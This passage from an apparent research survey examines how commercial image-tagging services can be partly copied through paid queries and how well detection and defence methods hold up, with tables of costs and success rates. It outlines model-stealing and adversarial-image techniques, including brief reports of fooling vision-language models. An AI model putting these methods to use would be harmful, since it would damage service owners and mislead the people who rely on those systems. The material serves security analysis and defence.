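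If the service can give a picture several labels, each label in S needs its own false-acceptance rate. These rates add up, so with 20 labels at 0.1% each, up to 2% of the pictures outside S could get at least one wrong label.

### Attacks on commercial vision services

Besides Copycat's attack on Azure's seven facial expressions, three studies have copied classifiers on commercial platforms.

*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) attacked six classifiers on five companies' platforms. The attacker starts with a pretrained network and some pictures from the target's domain, alters the pictures slightly to make the current copy unsure of its answer, sends them to the target, and retrains the copy's last layers on the labels that come back. The idea is that pictures near the border between two classes show most precisely where that border runs.

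Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *INVERSENET* (2021), copied a pornography filter from Alibaba Cloud that returned one of three labels. They trained a first copy on the target's answers to public pictures. They then trained a second network to turn a label into a typical picture of its class, and queried the target further with variations of these pictures.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, trained the copy on the attacker's unlabelled pictures before sending any queries. In one variant, the copy learned to match two distorted versions of the same picture. They then queried the original classifier with the pictures the copy was least certain about. They told Microsoft and Clarifai about the tests in advance and reported the results to both.

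The table gives each study's results at the largest budget for which it reports a figure. "NSFW" ("not safe for work") is a common name for filters that detect sexual or otherwise offensive pictures.

| Year | Platform and task | Classes | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Microsoft, traffic signs | 43 | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.9% | 76.1% accuracy |
| 2020 | Microsoft, flowers | 102 | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.7% | 88.1% accuracy |
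| 2020 | Google, flowers | 102 | 2,550 | not given | 89.2% | 88.1% accuracy |
| 2020 | IBM, faces of known people | 83 | 3,320 | not given | 84.9% | 83.7% accuracy |
| 2020 | Face++, facial expressions | 7 | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.1% | 70.8% accuracy |
| 2020 | Clarifai, NSFW | 2 | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.1% | 91.6% accuracy |
| 2021 | Alibaba, pornography | 3 | 5,000 | not given | not given | 80.5% fidelity |
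| 2023 | Microsoft, traffic signs | 43 | 4,000 | $8.00 | not given | 47.2% fidelity |
| 2023 | Microsoft, flowers | 17 | 1,500 | $3.00 | not given | 50.0% fidelity |
| 2023 | Clarifai, content moderation | 5 | 960 | $1.15 | not given | 85.1% fidelity |
| 2023 | Clarifai, NSFW | 2 | 1,800 | $2.16 | not given | 95.1% fidelity |

The costs are very low, but Yu and colleagues trained all the Microsoft, Google and IBM classifiers themselves, by uploading public datasets to those platforms. Only the Face++, Clarifai and Alibaba models were the companies' own. The researchers' traffic-sign classifier was also a weak target, since other classifiers of German traffic signs reached 98% accuracy.

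On traffic signs, the 2020 copy almost matched its target's accuracy, while the 2023 copy agreed with its target on less than half of the pictures, despite nearly twice as many queries. The two studies report different measures, but this can't explain the gap. The 2020 target was right on 77.9% of the pictures and its copy on 76.1%, so both were right, and therefore agreed, on at least 54%. The attacker in Zhao and colleagues even had the target's own training pictures. The most likely explanation is that the 2020 copy started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the 2023 copy learned its features from the attacker's own pictures. Even with random queries, the 2020 copy reached 70% accuracy.

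By the same arithmetic, the fidelity of the facial-expression copy could be anywhere from 43% to 99%, although its accuracy is only 1.3 percentage points below the target's.

Oddly, the 2020 copies of Microsoft's and Google's flower classifiers also have the same accuracy to two decimals, 88.14%. With random queries, the copies reached 79.2% for Microsoft but only 60.1% for Google, although the researchers had trained both targets on the same flowers. The identical figures may be a coincidence, since both tests probably used the same 1,020 pictures, but it would be useful to repeat the tests independently.

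In the Alibaba attack, increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 5,000 raised fidelity only from 76.9% to 80.5%. A copy that always gave the target's most common label would already agree with the target on at least a third of the pictures.

### What these attacks say about a general tagging service

All of these tasks were narrow, with at most 102 classes. The attackers knew what each target classified and had suitable pictures, so they didn't have to discover labels or find pictures of rare ones. The results are not evidence that anyone can copy a general service across all of its thousands of labels for a few dollars. Clarifai offered such a service, but both studies that used Clarifai attacked its content filters.

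The results are more relevant to a class-targeted copy, since a flower classifier with 102 classes resembles a set S of 102 flower labels from a larger list. About 25 queries per class were enough to copy the flower classifier, but the queries and test pictures all showed flowers, so the researchers never measured false acceptance. A copy of a tagging service's flower labels would also have to reject pictures of other things, such as wallpaper, cabbages and bridesmaids' dresses.

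The NSFW filters come closest to such a test, because "safe" works like "none of these". But half of the test pictures in the 2020 study were unsafe, a far larger share than most websites would see. If one picture in 100 is unsafe, and the copy's error rate of 8.4% applies equally to safe and unsafe pictures, only 9.9% of the pictures it flags will be unsafe. The original filter would reach only 10.5%, so the problem lies mostly in the task and the choice of threshold. Still, an attacker who saw only the copy's 91.6% accuracy would get the wrong impression of what it can do.

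### Which pictures teach a copy the most

A class-targeted attacker has a small budget and a clear task, so the choice of pictures could matter a lot. The 2020 and 2023 attacks favoured pictures the copy was uncertain about. *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks* (Wen, Backes and Zhang, 2024) gives a reason to start with typical pictures instead.

They scored each training picture by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a joint result among the participants. For a picture $z$ in a dataset $A$ of $N$ pictures, it is

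$$v(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{T \subseteq A\setminus\{z\}} \binom{N-1}{|T|}^{-1}\big[U(T\cup\{z\}) - U(T)\big],$$

where $U(T)$ is the accuracy of a model trained only on the pictures in $T$. The formula averages how much $z$ improves the model over all the sets that $z$ could join. Take a dataset of just two pictures, $a$ and $b$. Suppose a model is 10% accurate with neither, 30% with $a$, 20% with $b$ and 50% with both. Adding $a$ gains 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 25 points. The value of $b$ is 15. Together they account for the whole gain of 40. An exact calculation for thousands of pictures would mean training an impossible number of models, so Wen and colleagues used a fast approximation.

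They then copied three classifiers using either the most or the least valuable pictures. With 1,000 queries from the target's own training distribution, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 53.8% accuracy with the most valuable pictures and 33.3% with the least valuable. For a Tiny-ImageNet classifier with 200 classes, the figures were 19.3% and 9.3%. Both groups of CIFAR-10 pictures were spread almost evenly over the ten classes, so an uneven mix of classes doesn't explain the difference.

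The difference disappeared when the queries to the CIFAR-10 classifier were pictures of celebrities or images from Tiny-ImageNet. A picture's value depends on the task, so an attacker can't prepare one set of especially useful pictures and send it to every target. For a class-targeted copy, the attacker would have to work out the values again for each S.

The practical gain is probably smaller than these numbers, because the experiment compares the best pictures with the worst, while an attacker without the values would choose at random and get a mixture. Calculating the values also requires labelled pictures for the task, and an attacker who already has 50,000 of the right classes may have little need for the target.

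On average, the most valuable pictures lay farther from the borders between classes, which seems to contradict the finding from the 2020 attack. Both findings could be right if a new copy first needs clear examples of each class and only later benefits from difficult ones. With 10,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, ActiveThief's uncertainty rule did no better than random choice, which fits this explanation. Yu and colleagues could probably use difficult pictures earlier because their copies were already pretrained.

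### A working classifier for the chosen classes

Most obviously, a partial copy gives the attacker the service itself for the labels in S. The narrow attacks show that a few thousand queries can be enough to match a target's accuracy on up to about a hundred classes.

It is less clear how much of that ability came from the target. For several of these tasks, the attacker's pictures came from public datasets that already had human labels. The pictures used to copy Face++, for example, show 70 people posing seven known expressions. A network trained on the human labels might have done equally well without querying the target.

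### The target's systematic errors

A copy can reproduce the target's mistakes along with its correct answers, and an attacker can then search millions of pictures for more of them without paying for queries. But overall fidelity is a poor guide to how many mistakes the copy shares. If the target has accuracy $A$ and the copy has fidelity $F$, all the disagreements could fall on pictures that the target got wrong. The copy is therefore certain to repeat only a share

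$$1-\frac{1-F}{1-A}$$

of the target's errors. The NSFW copy from 2023 had a fidelity of 95.1%. If the target was 92.1% accurate on the same pictures, as it was in the 2020 test, the copy may have repeated as few as 38% of its mistakes.

Shared mistakes also don't prove that the copy learned them from the target, because some pictures are difficult for every classifier. A researcher could check by training a second network on human labels for the same pictures and counting how many of the target's mistakes it makes. Only the copy's shared mistakes beyond that number would be evidence of copying. None of the three studies of commercial platforms reports this comparison.

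The target's answers directly reveal its errors on pictures the attacker has already sent. For example, the class-matching test by Inkawhich and colleagues used a limited number of hard labels and no copy of the target to show that the target tended to label insects as spiders.

### Its vocabulary and hierarchy

As in the search for khachapuri, the answers also contain labels that the attacker didn't set out to copy. These are a sample of the wider vocabulary and show what kinds of labels it contains. When *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) sent 100 ImageNet photographs to Clarifai, the labels for one dog included "pug", "purebred", "friendship" and "adorable". A few such answers show that the service labels moods as well as objects, but not how many labels it has of either kind.

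Labels that appear together can reveal a hierarchy. If every picture labelled "tulip" is also labelled "flower", but many labelled "flower" aren't labelled "tulip", then "flower" is probably the parent. A handful of pictures isn't enough, because even after 20 tulips without an exception, the attacker can be 95% confident only that exceptions make up less than 14%. Labels might also appear together because of the choice of pictures, as when "sand" always comes with "beach" because all the attacker's pictures show beaches. A service that returns only ten labels per picture may also leave out the parent.

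All of this comes from the target's answers, and the attacker would learn it even without training a copy. The copy adds little, because the attacker assigned the names of its outputs and the relations between them.

### Pictures that also mislead the target

An attacker who has a copy can calculate which small changes to a picture would alter the copy's answer, and the target may then misclassify the changed picture too. This effect, called transfer, doesn't require the two models to have the same labels.

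*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* tested this on Clarifai in 2016. The researchers made the altered pictures with public ImageNet networks, so they had no copy of Clarifai's model and its labels differed from theirs. Most of the pictures designed to cause just any mistake did so. The researchers also made pictures designed to look like a particular wrong class, using either one network or four at once:

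| Pictures made with | Clarifai gave unrelated labels | Clarifai gave labels close to the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

One picture showed rosehips, and the researchers had altered it so that the ImageNet networks would label it a stupa, a Buddhist monument. Clarifai's labels for it included "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The change moved Clarifai's answer towards related labels, even though the service may not have had one for stupas. Pictures made with four ImageNet networks produced the exact intended label 38% of the time on a fifth with the same class list. Steering the answer therefore seems to have been harder on Clarifai, although the two tests counted success differently. Each group had only 100 pictures, the researchers judged by eye whether Clarifai's labels were related, and the changes to the pictures were fairly large.

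The same work suggests why causing any mistake is easier than causing a particular one. When the researchers altered a photograph of a fish step by step, the five ImageNet networks stopped recognising it at about the same point. With further changes, the networks' wrong labels differed from one another. A class-targeted copy may therefore be enough to mislead the target about pictures in S, since it has learned roughly where those classes end. It contains much less information about which label the target will give instead.

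Inkawhich and colleagues showed that even this is sometimes possible when the two models have no classes in common. They first recorded how the target labelled pictures of the attacker's own classes. If the target often labelled ladybugs as spiders, for example, they altered other pictures to resemble ladybugs in the attacker's model, and the target was then more likely to label them as spiders. This worked reliably for some classes in each of their tests, including one where the attacker's model had ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the target had 365 kinds of scene. The method depends on finding a related class, so it wouldn't work for every label.

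Newer studies have tested general labelling services. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested those of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. On average, the services labelled 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. Five existing methods of altering the pictures reduced this to between 23% and 36%, and the paper's own method reduced it further. The fall in accuracy is a better measure than the final accuracy, because Tencent's service labelled only 47% of the unaltered pictures correctly. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports successful transfer from a single ImageNet-type network to a Baidu service with more than 100,000 categories. The test used only 60 pictures, but it suggests that a very long list of labels doesn't by itself prevent transfer.

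Transfer also affects models that describe pictures in words. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 firmly described two versions of one portrait as showing different people. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates on 50 pictures of 96% against GPT-4o and 94% against GPT-5 by a lenient criterion, but only 8% and 24% by the paper's strictest keyword measure. How well attacks transfer depends on the choice of model. In *STROKE* (2026), which hid small parts of each picture, transfer was moderate between related convolutional networks (the older standard design for image models) and weaker between those and the newer transformers.

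Only the evidence for this disclosure includes general services with long lists of classes. It also shows that an attacker may not need a copy, because the results for Clarifai and Baidu's large service came from stand-in networks that had never been trained on the target's answers.

A good copy does seem to help in misleading the target. Zhao and colleagues made four copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2,000 queries each. Pictures altered using the two more faithful copies, which agreed with the target on 70% and 76% of inputs, misled it about 83% of the time. For the other two copies, which agreed on 41% and 45% of inputs, the rates were 59% and 51%. In a similar test on STL-10, with queries from outside the target's classes, pictures altered using the better copies again misled the target most often, but only about a third of the time. The researchers ran these ten-class target models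 themselves, so nobody has yet shown how much more effective a partial copy of a general service would make such attacks than public networks already do.

### What a partial copy does not establish

A copy that covers only 20 food labels gives almost no evidence about how the target labels tractors. Good results on those labels don't change this, because a service may have thousands of training pictures for one label and a few dozen for another. Even for the 20 labels, the results apply only to pictures like those in the test.

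The copy doesn't reveal the target's parameters either. If the target scores each label separately, the last layer has its own weights for each one, and the weights for "tractor" have no effect on the score for "khachapuri", so answers about S contain no information about the weights for labels outside S. All labels share the earlier layers, but many different settings of those layers give the same answers. For example, swapping two units in a layer together with all their connections changes the parameters without changing any output. Models that do the same job can also work quite differently inside. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports that, for most of the pictures it tested, the small changes that most affected one ImageNet network were almost unrelated to those that most affected another.

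The training data also stays hidden. Gong and colleagues' method reconstructs an average picture for each class, then varies it to get more queries. An average traffic sign can look a lot like real ones because all signs of one type are alike, but it doesn't show which photographs the owner used.

Finding out whether a particular picture was in the training set takes a separate attack, called membership inference. Wen and colleagues ran one that measures how much a picture must change before the target classifies it differently, since training pictures tend to lie farther from the borders between classes. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of pictures from outside the training set, the attack identified the most valuable training pictures about 10 times as often as the least valuable ones for CIFAR-10, and 28 times as often for Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker must already have the picture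 to run this test, and a class-targeted copy doesn't supply it.

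## What a large label space does to detection and defence

A long list of labels gives a tagging service some protection against copying. A complete copy takes millions of queries, each answer leaves out nearly all of the list, and a partial copy reveals little about the labels it lacks. But a long list also makes attackers harder to detect, because most detection methods flag queries that customers wouldn't normally send, and customers of a tagging service send photographs of almost anything.

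Even a huge number of varied queries doesn't prove bad intent. The GDELT Project's news images averaged at least nine million queries a month, about as many as an attacker would need in total to copy all 10,000 labels in the 1/rank model. An alarm based on volume or variety would have flagged GDELT long before it caught most attackers.

### Whether a secret list helps

A secret list slows an attacker down, because the attacker can't search for pictures of a label without knowing its name and can't tell how many labels are still missing. But the owner can't hide the labels that the service returns, because customers pay for them. In the 1/rank model, finding nearly all of the labels takes only 4% of the 9.8 million queries needed to collect 100 examples of the rarest one, so the length of the list accounts for most of the queries and secrecy adds little. Secrecy matters more if label frequencies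 fall more steeply, because much of the list then stays hidden for longer.

Keeping the label list secret protects rare labels best, since an attacker may never come across them. These may also be the labels most worth protecting, because public datasets contain few examples of them. Secrecy does much less to stop someone making a class-targeted copy, who can guess that a general service has labels for tulips and daisies. It also inconveniences honest customers, who can't check whether the service recognises what they need without sending it test pictures.

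### Filtering out pictures from outside the domain

Atli and colleagues built a filter that checks each query before it reaches the target. They froze the weights of a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer to tell the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested the filter using new ImageNet photographs as attack queries and the target's own test images as honest ones.

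| Target | Attack queries caught | Honest queries let through |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 99% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% |
| CUBS birds | 93% | 93% |
| Caltech-256 | 63% | 56% |

Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) object in *HODA* that the filter learned from the same source of images that the attacker used, which no owner could count on. The objection is fair, but Atli and colleagues also tried 20,000 photographs from Open Images, and every result was within three percentage points of the corresponding figure in the table. Both collections consist of ordinary web photographs, though, so the filter might still do worse against a more unusual source.

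The Caltech-256 result is worse than it looks, because attack queries are presumably a small minority. If one query in 100 comes from an attacker, attack queries make up half of what the filter stops for traffic signs but 1.4% for Caltech-256, where the filter also stops 44% of honest customers' queries.

The filter works poorly with Caltech-256 because its pictures resemble ImageNet's, and Atli and colleagues conclude that it suits specific tasks better than general classifiers with thousands of classes. They didn't test such a classifier, but their reasoning seems right. They expect the filter to do no better than random guessing if the attacker's pictures resemble the training data, and they consider this limit inherent in any method that looks for out-of-domain queries. For a general tagging service, an attacker can get such pictures by downloading ordinary photographs.

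### Giving misleading answers

The owner can answer a suspicious query wrongly instead of refusing it. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, start from the premise that all existing attacks send out-of-domain queries. They use the target's highest score, $y_{\max}$, to measure how familiar a picture is. To make this measure more reliable, they train the target to spread its scores evenly over the classes on pictures from an unrelated collection.

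A second model, $\hat h$, learns to give wrong answers. The customer receives a mixture of its answer and the target's:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,\hat h(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{1000\,(y_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

The factor of 1,000 makes this almost a switch. If the threshold $\tau$ is 0.5, a picture with a top score of 0.51 gets almost exactly the target's answer, and one with 0.49 gets almost exactly the wrong one.

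On a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, this defence reduced the copy's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence that distorts every answer. At that setting, it also reduced the target's own accuracy from 98.2% to 91.1%. Kariyappa and Qureshi's claim that honest users lose less than half a percentage point must therefore refer to milder settings.

Correia-Silva and colleagues rebuilt the defence for the Copycat thesis. The published code worked for only one task, so they wrote the missing code. They chose thresholds that flagged about 0.5% of held-out images from the target's training set. They then sent in-domain pictures from other sources, which are closer to what a real customer would send.

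| Target | Attack queries flagged | In-domain pictures from other sources flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| Flowers | 67.7% | 14.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 47.8% | 47.3% |

The attack queries in the last row were handwritten letters, so the defence rated digits from another collection about as suspicious as letters. Differences between the two implementations may explain some of this. But a customer whose picture gets flagged receives a wrong label without warning, which is probably worse than no label.

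A long list of labels undermines the measure as well as the premise. If the scores must add up to one, near-synonyms split the score between them. Five equally good labels for the same object would get at most 0.20 each, just below the threshold of 0.21 that the thesis used for flowers, even though the target recognised the object correctly. Scoring each label separately removes this problem, but then an attacker's photograph of a street should get as high a top score as a customer's. The pictures with low scores would mostly show rare or difficult subjects, which honest customers also send.

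### Measuring distances between queries

PRADA, another detection method, ignores the domain and looks at how an account's queries relate to one another. For each new picture $x_i$, it computes the distance to the nearest picture that the same account has already sent:

$$d_i = \min_{j<i}\|x_i - x_j\|.$$

PRADA assumes that an honest customer's distances follow a bell curve. It measures the fit with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. This works against attackers who generate queries by altering a few starting pictures, because their distances form a different pattern. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 500 queries each. PRADA caught 96.7% of the attacks that altered starting pictures, but only 4.4% and 1.6% of two kinds of attack that used natural photographs.

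Correia-Silva and colleagues tested PRADA on five classifiers of digits, traffic signs and objects. When they set the threshold by the original method, which avoids all false alarms on honest queries, PRADA caught none of Copycat's random photographs for all five classifiers. Other ways of choosing the threshold sometimes worked. On one digit classifier, a threshold of 0.92 caught more than 99% of the random photographs, but the same procedure gave a smaller digit classifier a threshold of 0.71, which caught none.

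The usable threshold even depended on the order of the pictures. For one traffic-sign classifier, it was 0.93 with the test images in their original order but only 0.80 after shuffling. Correia-Silva and colleagues found no common rule for setting the threshold and concluded that PRADA can't stop Copycat without flagging legitimate queries. PRADA was also slow, taking 6 hours and 40 minutes to process 100,000 queries, because it compares each picture with all the earlier ones.

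The bell curve seems a poor description of the images a tagging service's customers send. Someone who uploads a photo archive may send 30 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, followed by one of a beach. An attacker's random sample of web photographs could easily produce a smoother curve than that customer's uploads.

### Judging the whole account

A filter that is unreliable on single queries can still detect an attacker over many queries. The filter that failed on Caltech-256 flagged 63% of attack queries and 44% of honest ones. Over 500 queries, it would flag an attacker about 315 times and an honest customer about 220 times, with a standard deviation of about 11 for each. An alarm set at 268 flags would almost never be wrong, provided that the queries are independent and every honest customer's queries resemble the target's test set.

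Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used this kind of accumulation in HODA, with a better signal than the filter's. They save copies of the target at several points during its training and check when its answer to each picture stopped changing. A picture is easy if all the saved copies agree and hard if the answer kept changing until late in training. Attack queries include very few easy pictures, so HODA compares each account's mix of easy and hard pictures with the normal mix. On Caltech-256, it caught 99.9% to 100% of attacks after 100 queries, with almost no false alarms. The owner has to run 5 or 11 copies of the target for every query.

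So overlap between ordinary photographs doesn't by itself make detection impossible. But this test used random samples from the target's own test set to represent honest customers. Real customers of a tagging service send more specialised images, such as flowers from a florist or dented cars from an insurer.

*D-ADD*, from 2025, deals with such narrow customers by making a separate comparison for each class. It keeps an account's most recent 16 or 32 queries and groups them by the label the target gave them. For each class $c$, it compares the group's average position $m_c$ and spread $C_c$ in the target's internal representation with those of the training images, $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$. If $n_c$ of the $N$ recent queries fall in class $c$, the account's score is

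$$\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\Big[\|\mu_c-m_c\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_c + C_c - 2(\Sigma_c C_c)^{1/2}\big)\Big].$$

With only one internal feature, the bracket is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training pictures of dogs, and an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on an account's dog pictures, the bracket equals 9 + 1 = 10. An account whose score exceeds the threshold gets random labels.

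This reduced the accuracy of Knockoff Nets' copies from 87.1% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.3% to 3.2% on CIFAR-100, close to guessing. In the same comparison, the CIFAR-100 copy still reached 51.0% under Adaptive Misinformation. The detector also worked when honest customers used only three of a target's classes, catching at least 94% of the attack queries while letting 95% of these customers' queries through. The other 5% would be a serious problem in practice, since a customer with a million photographs would get random labels for 50,000 of them. At the stricter setting used in the copying tests, the target lost up to 0.37 percentage points of accuracy, although the paper's text gives the loss as below 0.1%.

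D-ADD relies on honest queries resembling the training data more than attack queries do. On a general tagging service, the opposite could be true, because a customer's photos of circuit boards may resemble the training data less than the popular web pictures an attacker downloads. D-ADD also needs a reliable average and spread for every label, which are hard to estimate for a rare label with a few dozen training images. Account-level methods in general become less effective when an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts.

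### Shorter answers, higher prices and quotas

An owner can also make copying less rewarding without trying to identify the attacker. The owner can return fewer labels or no scores, which reduces a copy's accuracy more when the list of classes is long and the queries are poorly suited to the target. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that distorting the scores while leaving the top label unchanged was only marginally better than no defence, because the attacker can ignore the scores and train on the label.

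Returning fewer labels also makes a tagging service much less useful to its customers. If a picture of a dog on a beach gets only the label "dog", anyone who searches the archive for beaches will miss it. This matters less for a narrow classifier, which can do its job with a single label.

A service can also discourage copying by raising its price. Correia-Silva and colleagues estimated the price at which querying a service would cost as much as having people label the training set. It ranged from $1.68 per thousand queries for pedestrians to $90.15 for the 101 human actions. For facial expressions it was $3.80, compared with the $1.00 that Microsoft charged for a similar service.

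Their estimate for human actions implies a labelling cost of about 2.5 cents per image. At that rate, a tagging service would have to charge about $25 per thousand queries, roughly 17 times Google's list price, before labelling the same pictures by hand became cheaper. An honest customer with a million photographs would then pay $25,000 instead of about $1,500. The 2.5-cent estimate is probably too low for a long list, because a person takes much longer to choose among 10,000 labels than among 101. A long list therefore makes each of the target's answers more valuable to a copier, which partly offsets the larger number of queries the copier needs.

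A long list of labels strengthens quotas more than any other defence. With a limit of 100,000 queries a month, an attacker could send the 2,550 queries used to copy the flower classifiers on the first day, but collecting the 9.8 million answers for a full list of 10,000 labels would take more than eight years. Under that limit, GDELT would have needed about 450 years to process its news images, so the owner would have to make exceptions for large customers and decide which of them to trust. Atli and colleagues think quotas and identity checks only slow an attacker down and make the service less useful for everyone else.

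### Marking the target

A watermark can help an owner prove that a model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. Correia-Silva and colleagues tested Entangled Watermarks, a method in which the owner adds a small pattern to some training pictures of one class and trains the target to label them as another. The training makes the target recognise marked pictures by features it also uses for normal ones, so a copy tends to learn the planted label along with the normal ones. The owner can later send marked pictures to a suspected copy and see whether it gives the planted label.

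The table shows how often the planted label came up, after subtracting the rate for models without a watermark.

| Task | Target | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 71.9% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.3% | 16.5% |

The copies reproduced the watermark about as well as the targets did, so the low figure for CIFAR-10 comes from a weak mark in the target, not from copying. Even a weak mark can be good evidence, because copies of unmarked CIFAR-10 targets gave the planted label to only 0.3% of marked pictures. If the owner sends 100 marked pictures to a copy of an unmarked target, the chance that it gives the planted label five or more times should be less than 1 in 50,000. A copy of the marked target would give it about 17 times on average.

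The side effects of marking a classifier could be a bigger problem for a tagging service. The marked digit classifier gave the planted label to 99% of Copycat's random photographs, and the marked CIFAR-10 classifier gave it to 44%. This hardly matters to someone who sends only digits, but a tagging service's customers do send random photographs. Training on ordinary photographs would probably limit the damage, though these experiments can't show by how much.

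A long list of labels makes a partial copy less likely to contain the owner's mark. If the owner plants the mark in one label out of 10,000, a copy of 20 randomly chosen labels has a 0.2% chance of including that label. To have a better chance of catching such copies, the owner would need to mark many labels, and each mark risks causing wrong answers. The owner must also query the suspected model to check for the mark, which is impossible if the copier keeps the model private.

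These tests stop at 1,000 classes, and most stop far earlier, so none of them covers a target with thousands of labels.

| Measure | Main cost to honest customers | Most classes in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Secret list | can't check what the service recognises | no test in these studies |
| Out-of-domain filter | refused queries, up to 44% | 256 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | wrong labels without warning | 100 |
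| PRADA | false alarms and slow processing | 100 |
| HODA | 5 or 11 model runs per query, which the owner may charge for | 256 |
| D-ADD | random labels after a false alarm | 100 |
| Shorter answers | missing labels and scores | 1,000 |
| Higher prices | larger bills | 101, as a cost estimate only |
| Quotas | long waits for large collections | no test in these studies |
| Entangled Watermarks | possible wrong labels | 10 |
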